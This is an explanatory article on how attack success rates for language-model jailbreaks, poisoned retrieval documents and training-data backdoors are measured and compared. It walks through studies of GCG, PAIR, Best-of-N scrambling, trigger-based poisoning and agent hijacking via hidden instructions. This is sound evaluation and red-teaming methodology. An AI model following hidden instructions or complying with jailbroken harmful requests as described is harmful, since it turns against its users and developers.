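# Reproducing and comparing attack success rates for jailbreaks and data poisoning of language models

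## What an attack success rate measures and what it depends on

A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies that offer one as a chatbot usually train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a phishing website, and want it to answer ordinary questions correctly. To test how well a model does both under attack, security researchers try an attack many times and publish the percentage of attempts that work, called the attack success rate (ASR). Developers use this figure to check whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one. People who invent attacks cite it to show that theirs work better than previous ones.

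Written out, the rate is only a fraction:

attack success rate = cases that count as successes ÷ cases tested

If a model complies with 30 of 50 harmful requests, the attack success rate is 60%. The rate depends on how evaluators define a case and what they count as a success.

The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues call this misleading in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), because the rate reflects the attacker's goals, and one goal, such as one harmful request, may get many attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also define it as a share of goals rather than of single responses in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Suppose a tester sends ten requests three times each and gets six harmful answers out of thirty, all to the same four requests. The rate is 20% per answer and 40% per request, if one harmful answer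 in three is enough for a request to count as a success.

Most attacks also have settings, and the success rate depends on which of them are counted. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack on one small open model under nine settings. The best setting succeeded on 69% of the requests, and the average over all nine was 39.7%. Counting a request as a success if any of the attack's three prompt templates worked on it gave 88%. A paper could report any of these figures as the attack's success rate.

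The number of attacks counted as successful depends on who judges them and by what rule. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted a false passage among the documents that a question-answering system searches and saved its answers to 100 questions. A plain text search found the attacker's false answer in 60 of them. A second language model, asked whether each answer endorsed the false claim, counted 35 that did and marked another nine as uncertain. Unlike this stricter test, the text search counts answers that mention the false claim in order to dispute it.

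### Three kinds of attack

A *jailbreak* changes a prompt, or the settings under which a model runs, so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker might translate the request into a language with few speakers, present it as fiction, or raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each next word is. Because the model itself doesn't change, a single test only requires sending a prompt and reading the answer.

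*Poisoned documents* affect systems that search a collection of documents before they answer, as many chatbots do. An attacker who can add a text to that collection can influence the answer without talking to the model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) names edited Wikipedia pages and fake news as ways to do this. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) considers a single file that reaches a user's own computer, perhaps through spam.

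*Poisoned training data* reaches the model earlier. The attacker plants examples in the text the model learns from, and the model keeps the resulting behaviour wherever it runs. For example, a company might train a support chatbot on old customer conversations, some of which an attacker wrote to make the bot promise a refund whenever a certain phrase appears. Measuring this kind of attack takes a lot of compute, because each new variation of the poison requires training the model again.

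The vocabulary is somewhat inconsistent. "Poisoning" covers both planted documents and planted training examples, and so does "backdoor", the usual word for a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Vassilev, in slides on the website of the US standards agency NIST, lists poisoning under attacks at training time, but Chaudhari and colleagues use "backdoor poisoning" for an attack that involves no training. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of the field by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), uses the clearer terms "test-time" and "training-time" backdoors. "Corpus" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the documents a system searches or the text a model learns from. A claim that an attack needs "one poisoned sample" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows whether the sample went into the searched documents or the training data.

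### How a retrieval system answers a question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches before it answers. For instance, a system that searches Wikipedia might be asked "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", a harmless example question from Zou and colleagues.

Before anyone asks a question, a program called an encoder turns each text in the corpus into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences, used 2,681,468 passages with 768 numbers each. When someone asks a question, an encoder turns it into a list of the same length. The *retriever* then computes a similarity score between the question and each text. A common choice is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

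As an example with lists of only two numbers, let the question be (0.6, 0.8). A passage on OpenAI's management is (0.5, 0.8), one on its offices is (0.7, 0.3), and one on its early history is (0.9, −0.2). The management passage scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.94, the offices passage scores 0.66, and the history passage scores 0.38. The retriever keeps the *k* highest-scoring texts. Zou et al. and Chaudhari et al. both used *k* = 5 by default. With *k* = 2, the retriever keeps the passages on management and offices. The system puts these texts into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the texts, and the language model writes "Sam Altman".

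Now an attacker adds a text claiming that the CEO is Tim Cook, worded so that its embedding is (0.6, 0.75). It scores 0.96, ranks first and displaces the passage on offices. The model then receives one true text and one false text, and may base its answer on either.

So the retriever has to select the false text, and the text then has to sway the model. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The attacker doesn't fully control either. If the corpus had held two more passages on OpenAI's management, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98, the retriever would not have selected the false text and the same attack would have failed.

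A tester can count all questions in the denominator or only those for which the retriever picked the poisoned text. Chaudhari and colleagues report retrieval failures separately. In one experiment, they tried to make a model refuse questions about the iPhone. Retrieval failed for 9.3% of the questions, and with the poisoned document in place the model refused 93.3% of the time. If every failed retrieval counts as a failed attack, the success rate over all questions is 0.907 × 0.933, or about 85%.

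### The parts of a measurement

The iPhone experiment also illustrates the other terms. The *target model*, the one under attack, was Gemma-2B, a small open model from 2024. Many attackers develop an attack on a different model, one they can inspect, and then try it on a target they can't. The *attack objective*, what the attacker wants to happen, was a refusal to answer. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried to produce biased opinions, threats against the user and leaks of the retrieved documents. The *trigger* was the word "iphone". The attacker wants the system to retrieve the poisoned document only when a question contains that word, and to behave normally otherwise. The system searched MS MARCO, a public collection of more than eight million passages.

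*Test requests* are the inputs on which the tester computes the rate, here 25 user questions containing the trigger. In a jailbreak study they are harmful requests, such as the 50 that Nguyen and colleagues took from AdvBench, a public list. The *judge* is the person or method that decides whether an answer counts as a success, and it tends to change with the objective. Chaudhari and colleagues read the answers themselves to see whether a model had threatened the user, but counted correct uses of the email function to see whether it had sent an email nobody asked for. Judges of every kind make mistakes, which directly affect the rate.

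A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, so two runs of a program with the same seed make the same choices. Chaudhari and colleagues ran each experiment with three seeds and reported the average. From a single run, a reader cannot tell whether a high success rate is due to the attack or to chance.

The outcome an attacker wants can also occur without an attack. Gemma-2B declined to answer 52.0% of the iPhone questions when there was no attack, because a system that answers from documents often responds with "I don't know". This *no-attack rate* was zero for the biased opinions that Chaudhari and colleagues wanted to produce. A 93% success rate is therefore much weaker evidence of the attack's effect when the goal is refusal than when the goal is a biased opinion.

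### Three questions behind the word "reproducible"

Someone who doubts a published rate may want to know any of three things, and it helps to decide which before starting.

To test whether an attack success rate can be reproduced, researchers can rerun the paper's original code with the same data, poisoned texts and version of the target model. If the result differs, something has changed that the paper did not specify, such as a random seed, or a model that its owner has updated without announcing it.

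It is hard for a second team to reproduce an attack success rate by writing its own program from the description in a paper. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) lists details that papers often fail to communicate and that can change the rate, including the precision at which the computer stores the model's numbers, the system message (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and the treatment of blank spaces.

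Getting exactly 93.3% for the trigger "iphone" on every run of the code does not establish that the attack works for other triggers, such as a name that few people ask about, or for other corpora and models. Conversely, a new implementation can produce a success rate ten points lower while the conclusion that the attack succeeds more often than not holds on every model tested.

The usual terms do little to distinguish these questions. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) finds a bewildering number of terms, which often conflict, and singles out "reproducibility" and "replicability" as the most troublesome. Many authors follow the definitions in *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Under these, a result is reproducible if an independent group gets it with the original authors' materials, and replicable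 if the group gets it with its own. These definitions give the first two questions separate names, but ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so "replicated" in an older paper may mean that somebody re-ran the code. The third question has no agreed term. "Generalisability" is a common choice, but *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) lists it, along with "robustness", among the terms that different authors use for different things.

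Real studies often fall between the three. *TriShieldRAG* reuses poisoned texts released by Zou and colleagues and describes its success rates as directly comparable with theirs because the corpus, the questions, the number of poisoned texts per question and k are all the same. The size of the corpus, the five poisoned texts per question and the k of five do match Zou and colleagues' default set-up, but *TriShieldRAG* used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 instead of their default, Contriever. The encoder produces the similarity scores that help determine which texts the model reads, so a gap between the two sets of rates could come from the encoder as easily as from a defence.

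### The choices behind one published rate

Beyer and colleagues split an evaluation into data, attack algorithm and judging, and find sources of error in each. Poisoning attacks add the trigger and the corpus, which jailbreak studies usually don't need. The table lists the choices roughly in the order they arise when someone measures a rate and then checks it or compares it with others.

| Choice | Examples | What depends on it |
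|---|---|---|
| What the rate estimates, and how many attempts each request gets | One answer per request; any of 100 answers | Whether a single lapse makes the whole request a success |
| Test requests and judge | 50 harmful requests; text search, judge model or human reader | Which answers enter the numerator |
| Objective and trigger of a poisoned document | Refusal or biased opinion; "iphone" or another name | How often the outcome occurs anyway, and how strongly the model resists it |
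| Corpus that receives the document | Wikipedia or web pages; one poisoned text or five; the encoder and k | Whether the retriever picks the poisoned text, and what the model reads beside it |
| Trigger, dose and clean data in training-data poisoning | A phrase; the number of poisoned examples; the amount of ordinary text around them | Whether the model learns the behaviour, and whether it stays hidden without the trigger |
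| Settings of the attack and configuration of the target | Prompt template and search steps; temperature and system message | How hard the attack tries, and how the target responds |
| Amount of repetition | 25 questions or 500; one seed or three | How far the rate could move by chance |
| Materials the authors release | Code, poisoned texts, model version, saved answers | Whether anyone else can get the number again |
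| Rates to set beside it | A rival's printed figure; a fresh run of the rival method on the same requests | Whether a gap comes from the attacks or from the set-ups |

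## Stating what is estimated and how many attempts are allowed

If one jailbreak succeeds on 65% of a list of harmful requests and another on 40%, the first does better on that list. Researchers usually want to claim that it is the better attack in general. Chouldechova and colleagues, who use these two invented figures, point out that this broader claim also covers requests nobody has tested. Anyone who makes it is using 65% as an estimate of the first jailbreak's success rate on a wider set of requests. Statisticians call the quantity they want to estimate the *estimand*.

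### The threat model

To define the estimand of an attack success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to write out a *threat model* with three parts. The *success criteria* define which answers an error-free judge would count as harmful. The *goal distribution* is the population of harmful requests the researchers care about, from which the test requests are sampled. The *conditions* cover what the attacker knows and may do, such as whether they can inspect the target model or have to develop the attack on a different one. The estimand is the probability that the attack achieves a goal drawn from that population under those conditions.

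Two attack success rates are worth comparing only if their estimands are comparable (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate is a good estimate of its own estimand (*measurement validity*). Comparing the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one would fail the first requirement. A list of test requests padded with harmless ones fails the second, as does a judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on another. Testing more requests reduces random error but fixes neither problem.

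Most of the trouble with coherence comes from the number of attempts. A threat model that leaves it out doesn't define a single estimand.

### One attempt or many

An attacker can usually resend a failed request, and the chatbot may answer differently because its word choice is partly random. The *one-shot rate* is the fraction of requests that succeed when each is tried once. The *best-of-K rate* is the fraction that succeed at least once in K attempts.

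The link between the two takes one line of probability. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

A request that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 392.

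The best-of-K rate for a whole list is the average of this expression over all the requests, so it depends on how p varies from one request to the next. If every request in a list of 100 has p = 0.2, the one-shot rate is 20% and the best-of-49 rate is above 99.99%. If 20 of the requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the one-shot and best-of-49 rates are both 20%, because extra attempts don't change the outcome for any request. For a given one-shot rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when every request has the same p and lowest when every p is either 0 or 1.

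In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured how repeated attempts affect the success rate of *agent hijacking*. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads while working for a user. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI staff tried to get an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to carry out five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

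Later models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for hidden instructions of this kind at one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat quotes figures from Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The last column of the table shows what the formula would predict if every case had the same chance of success.

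| Target | One attempt | More attempts | Measured rate | Rate if all chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

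For Opus 4.5, the equal-chance formula is nearly right at ten attempts but far off at 100, because attacks succeed early on the easy cases and almost always fail on the rest. The 63% success rate at 100 attempts therefore can't be calculated from the 4.7% rate at one attempt alone. Success rates also depend on the test conditions. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed.

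Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can also depend on the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. One was ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write strings of text that weaken a target's refusals. The other randomly changed letters and capitalization in the request. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

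### Several meanings of "Top-1"

Many papers, but not all, use the label "Top-1" for the best-of-K rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some researchers use it for a rate that counts a request as a success if any of several prompt templates works on it, while others compute a separate rate for each template and report the highest as "Top-1".

Maple and colleagues got success rates of 88% and 69% from the same attack because they measured it for two kinds of attacker. The 88% is for an attacker who tries every template on every request, and the 69% is for one who picks a single setting and uses it for every request.

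Even the 69% is somewhat generous to the attacker, because it assumes they know in advance which setting is best. When researchers pick the best setting using the same requests they use for the published rate, some of that setting's lead over the others may be due to luck. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore separate *in-sample* rates, where researchers tune the attack on the test requests, from *transfer* rates, where they tune it on one set of requests and test it on another.

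### 392 answers against one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison involves Generation Exploitation, a 2023 jailbreak. This attack keeps a request's wording fixed and varies the *decoding settings*, the rules by which a model picks each next word. Its inventors drew eight answers from each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model then selected the most harmful-looking answer, and a separate judge decided whether that answer counted as a success.

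The inventors of Generation Exploitation compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of odd characters to the request and improves the string step by step. They ran GCG for 500 steps on each request and generated one answer with the final string. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, Generation Exploitation had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, and they concluded that their attack was more effective.

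But Generation Exploitation's 89% counts a request as a success if any of 392 attempts works, whereas GCG's 31% allows only one attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly count as a success for Generation Exploitation and almost certainly not for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more coherent test that would also give GCG 392 attempts, by sampling an answer for each of 392 strings from its 500 steps. Until someone runs that test, the two figures don't show which attack is better.

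They then asked how much of the 89% came from varying the settings and how much from repetition alone. For each of the same 100 requests, they drew 49 answers from each of the 49 combinations, or 240,100 answers per model, so that they could compare one answer with 49 at fixed settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate with one answer was about 20% under nearly all the settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

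The reason is how p varies across requests. At higher temperatures, many requests that had frequently succeeded did so less often, while others that had never succeeded now did so occasionally. For example, if two requests have success chances of 40% and 0%, the one-shot rate is 20% and the best-of-49 rate is 50%, since one request always fails. If the chances are 30% and 10%, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is above 99%.

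So on this model the varied settings helped mainly by making answers more diverse, which benefits only an attacker who draws many of them. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings gave some benefit even to an attacker who draws a single answer.

A best-of-K rate also assumes the attacker can spot the one harmful answer among K. That is easy for an insulting poem but hard for a recipe that only a chemist could check. For Generation Exploitation, the assumption made little difference. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the scoring model to pick the answer, as a real attacker might, the rate was only modestly lower than when they used the judge.

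### Plain repetition as a baseline

If repetition alone can raise a rate this much, researchers should compare a jailbreak that gets K attempts with the plain request sent K times, rather than just once, as they often do.

Chouldechova and colleagues tried the stricter test on 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Llama 2 7B Chat had been one of the safest models in that comparison, and it had complied with 31% of the plain requests on a single attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each plain request at a temperature of 2.0, at least one answer was harmful for 83% of the requests. On the same model, the best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

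The best jailbreak's success rate is five percentage points higher than that of plain repetition, but a different judge scored each, so the gap doesn't show that the jailbreak adds five points. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most answers, but they didn't measure the agreement, and a slightly stricter or looser judge could easily move a rate by five points. A fair comparison would need the same judge to score both sets of answers. Anyone repeating the test should also check which model was used, because the main text names Llama 2 7B Chat, while the appendix on the set-up mentions the 13B version in connection with these requests.

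Plain repetition is not always so effective. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeated each request but randomly scrambled letters, changed capitals and swapped some characters before each attempt, while keeping the request readable. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list, and reviewed by hand every answer that the automatic judge flagged. With 500 attempts per request at a temperature of 1, the scrambled requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as plain ones on three leading models of the time. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, scrambling reached 24%, which implies about 7% for plain repetition.

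The 7% and the 83% come from different models, requests, temperatures and judges, so neither is a general resampling baseline. Researchers have to measure the baseline in each study, using the same target and judge as the attack.

Hughes and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests on one attempt, 41% with 100 scrambled attempts and 78% with 10,000. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the model's answers, lowered the final rates for text by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. Scrambling the input therefore provides much of the variety that would otherwise come from a high temperature.

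### Working out the rate for other numbers of attempts

Testing 159 requests 10,000 times each takes up to 1.59 million answers per model. Many researchers prefer to collect fewer answers and calculate the rest.

For a smaller number of attempts than they have already made, this is simple. Suppose a tester has saved n answers to a request, of which c were harmful. The chance that K answers picked at random from the n include at least one harmful one is

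1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items out of n. With 49 saved answers and one success, the best-of-10 rate for that request is 10/49, or about 20%. Averaging over the requests gives the rate for the list. A paper whose authors release every verdict therefore lets readers compute the rate for any K up to n, while a paper that gives only a best-of-49 rate doesn't.

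Estimating the success rate over many attempts from the results of fewer attempts is harder than the reverse. Suppose we estimate p, a request's chance of success on each attempt, from 100 attempts and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that failed all 100 times gets an estimate of p = 0, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. But its real chance might be one in 500, in which case it would probably succeed within 1,000 attempts.

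Feng and colleagues get round this by estimating how the chances are spread over the whole list, using a flexible family of curves called the Beta distribution. They show that the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where the number α describes how thickly the requests crowd near p = 0. If R(n) is the measured rate after n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is

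R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n ÷ N)^α

For example, with a success rate of 60% after 100 attempts and an exponent α = 0.4, the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. A smaller α means that more requests are nearly impossible to break and that the success rate grows more slowly with additional attempts.

Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, the method predicted the best-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per request with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, against 12.0 for the obvious method. For random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6%, and the method predicted 89.4%, while the obvious one predicted 77.2%. The fitted α applies only to the attack, target, judge and list of requests it was fitted to.

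Researchers disagree about how far such predictions can reach. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same factor. Using data from 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but underestimated it for the models that proved weakest. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found slow growth of this general kind for plain requests, but much faster, exponential growth when the attacker adds adversarial text to the prompt.

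*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both results. It argues that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law, and that the switch to exponential growth may reflect the limited number of test requests. Once the easier requests on a finite list have succeeded, the remaining failures come from the hardest breakable one. If its chance of success per attempt is p, those failures shrink like (1 − p)^N over N attempts, which is exponential. A longer list would probably contain harder requests and postpone the switch. The evidence therefore supports predictions over a tenfold increase in attempts on the same list, but not a forecast for a million attempts or a claim that every request will eventually succeed.

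### Requiring the same prompt to work every time

Some attackers need reliability more than a single success. Someone who sells a jailbreak prompt, for example, wants it to work every time a buyer uses it. The matching measure counts a prompt as a success only if all k tries succeed, which happens with probability p^k. A prompt that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

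Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) turned this idea into a metric called Consistency for Attack Success (CAS). They applied it to four attacks: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model keeps rewriting the request, while Crescendo works up to the request over several turns of conversation. They targeted five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and used two versions of Llama Guard 3, a model made for classifying harmful text, as judges.

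In the test that Monteuuis and colleagues call CAS-eval, a prompt counts as a success only if the judge returns the verdict "harmful" k times in a row. Requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points, with PAIR falling from 96% to 80%. In their summary, they report drops of up to 30 points.

The drop comes from the judge giving inconsistent verdicts on borderline answers, so it doesn't show that jailbreak prompts often fail on a second use. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, the drop disappeared. If the target model had been writing a new answer for each verdict, its own randomness should still have lowered the rate. With the judge's temperature at 1.0, the ten-verdict rate for Crescendo was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0. The exact size of the effect is uncertain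 because Monteuuis and colleagues describe an evaluation set of ten prompts, on which one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points.

Hughes and colleagues tested the reliability of prompts more directly by taking scrambled prompts that had succeeded once and sending each to the same model another 100 times. At temperature 1, text prompts produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The averages were 25% for requests shown as images and 15% for spoken ones. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly always or nearly never. So the 78% that Best-of-N reached on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the share of requests for which a long search found at least one prompt that worked. An attacker who reused those prompts would succeed considerably less often on a single try.

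Attackers can select for reliable prompts. Monteuuis and colleagues ran a second test, CAS-gen, in which the search accepted a prompt only after it had succeeded several times with different seeds. Requiring ten successes instead of one raised the later ten-verdict rate by 12 to 30 percentage points. Two teams that both run "Best-of-N" can therefore get quite different prompts if one stops at the first success and the other requires ten.

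The appropriate rate depends on the harm. If an attacker can approach an agent repeatedly and needs to steal a password file only once, the best-of-K rate is the relevant one. If the attacker gets one email past a spam filter and the agent reads it once, the one-shot rate describes the risk better.

### Attempts, queries and compute

Giving two attacks the same number of attempts makes a comparison fair only if the attempts take about the same amount of computation. An attempt with Generation Exploitation is one answer from the model, while an attempt with GCG can be one answer after 500 search steps, each of which requires running a model many times.

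Counting *queries*, the messages that reach the target model, solves part of the problem. A company can see, limit and charge for queries, so counting them suits attacks on a commercial chatbot. But the count leaves out any work the attacker does beforehand on their own computer. For example, an attacker who develops a GCG string on an open model and sends it once to a closed model has used a single query.

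*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Running a language model takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens operations, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with seven billion parameters therefore needs about 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer. One step of GCG on the same model tries 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient, which the paper counts as three more runs. With a 100-token text, this step takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or about 183 trillion operations, before the model writes any answer.

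They compared GCG with PAIR and with JailBroken, an attack that puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates. Each attack got up to ten queries per request. On Tulu 3 8B before any safety training, all three attacks reached 100% success. However, the average compute per request needed to succeed on half of the requests, including the judge's operations, was 9 trillion operations for the templates, 11 trillion for PAIR and 59 trillion for GCG. On Qwen2.5 7B, a table of success rates alone would put PAIR first, with 97% after ten queries against 94% for the templates, but PAIR took 70% more compute than the templates to succeed on half of the requests.

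GCG reached 73% on Qwen2.5 7B with ten queries, which allowed only ten search steps, whereas the comparison with Generation Exploitation gave it 500. The 73% therefore measures GCG on a small budget and is little evidence of how well it performs when run in full.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) also compared attacks on a common scale of operations in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. They covered optimisation like GCG, rewriting by a language model, repeated sampling, and genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate successful prompts. For each type, they fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Attacks that rewrite the prompt in ordinary language tended to be more successful than optimisation for the same compute, which agrees with what Ehghaghi and colleagues found for PAIR and GCG.

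Counting compute also makes ready-made prompts look almost effortless, because it leaves out the work of the people who wrote them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the extreme case of an attacker who looks up a working jailbreak in a list, which counts as zero operations. It argues that such prompts lose their value quickly, since developers can block them in the next model. That is reasonable in the long run, but it doesn't help a developer whose current model is vulnerable to a prompt on the list.

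Human effort can matter more than any of these units. Staff at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote hijacking attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the success rate on held-out tasks from 11%, for the strongest existing attack, to 81%. Counting attempts or operations leaves out the time staff spent developing these attacks. People also learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent and 1 − (1 − p)^K doesn't apply to them. In a competition that CAISI helped analyse, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The organisers divided successful attacks by total attempts, so every failed experiment on the way to a working attack lowered the rate.

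Operations are also hard to calculate for closed models, because the formula requires the number of parameters, which the models' owners rarely publish. Money is often the easiest substitute. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 scrambled attempts on GPT-4o at $9, for a success rate of 50%. Prices change, but a reader can recalculate the cost from the number of queries and their length. It is therefore most useful to publish the success rate at every number of attempts from one up to the limit, along with what an attempt consists of and how many queries and tokens it uses. A reader can then work out the success rate for an attacker with one try, a hundred dollars or a week of computing time.

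## Choosing the test requests and deciding which answers count

Two testers can run the same jailbreak on the same model, with the same number of attempts, and get different success rates because they sent different harmful requests or disagreed about which answers count as successes. A poor choice of requests or judge moves the measured rate away from the quantity the testers want to estimate. Attacks on retrieval systems are tested with ordinary user questions instead of harmful requests, but the judges make the same kinds of mistake.

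### Five lists of harmful requests

Most researchers take their requests from a public list. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak papers and found that most used AdvBench, a list of 520 requests from 2023. A language model wrote the requests, and many are repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. An attack that gets past a model's refusal to discuss bombs can therefore add 4.6 percentage points (24/520) to its success rate, while success on a request that appears only once adds 0.2 points.

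HarmBench (2024) has 400 test requests, labeled by subject and type. Some come with a background text that the model is supposed to use, and others ask for copyrighted material.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful requests, chosen to be distinct and possible to fulfil in text, in ten categories from OpenAI's usage policies. About half are new, and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its counterpart asks which businesses have illegally used donations. The pairs let a tester check whether a defence that lowers the attack success rate also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

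StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories, with at least 50 in each. Souly and colleagues wrote most of the requests themselves. They kept a request only if leading models refused it and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The second condition makes answers easy to check and safe to publish, but it excludes requests whose answers are hard to find, where a model's help would matter most.

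For GuidedBench, Huang and colleagues started from 1,823 requests in six earlier lists, kept 200 and rewrote most of them. They removed requests that models don't refuse, requests set in an invented scenario, vague requests, and requests that only sound criminal. Their example of the last kind asks how to clear fingerprints "illegally", and removing that word makes the question harmless without changing the answer. All the models they planned to test refuse the 180 core requests. The other 20 concern subjects such as legal advice, which different companies' models handle differently.

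| List | Requests | Distinguishing feature | Topics covered, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | A language model wrote it, with many near-duplicates | 6 |
| HarmBench | 400 | Some requests have a background text or concern copyright | 14 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | A harmless counterpart for every request | 13 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Answers that a person can check | 10 |
| GuidedBench | 200 | A separate marking guide for every request | 20 |

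The last column follows Huang and colleagues' classification, which is only a rough guide. It lists AdvBench as having no requests about dangerous items, a topic that includes bombs, but Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench. It also lists StrongREJECT as having no pornographic content, although sexual content is one of its six categories.

### How the mix of requests changes the rate

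An attack's overall success rate depends on the mix of requests in the test list, even when the attack and the model stay the same. Suppose an attack succeeds on 70% of requests about fraud and 20% of requests about weapons. On a list with equal numbers of each, its success rate is 45%. If four fifths of the requests are about fraud and the other fifth are about weapons, the rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. If those proportions are reversed, it is 30%.

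In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) combined each of 100 requests, 60 from a list called MaliciousInstruct and 40 from AdvBench, with nine known attacks and sent the resulting 900 prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The share of prompts the model did not refuse was 58.1% for MaliciousInstruct, 42.8% for AdvBench and 52.0% overall. With 20 requests from MaliciousInstruct and 80 from AdvBench, the same rates for each list would have given 45.9% overall. Part of the gap between the lists comes from their subjects. When Bin Safi adjusted for subject, the gap shrank from 15.3 to 11.4 percentage points, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

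If a paper gives a separate rate for each category, readers can calculate the total for any mix of categories. These rates are less useful for deciding which kind of harm a model is most prone to because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, nobody calibrates the difficulty of requests across categories. The hate speech requests, for example, may be harder for a model to handle safely than the adult content requests. The comparison makes sense if the requests in each category are a sample of what real users send.

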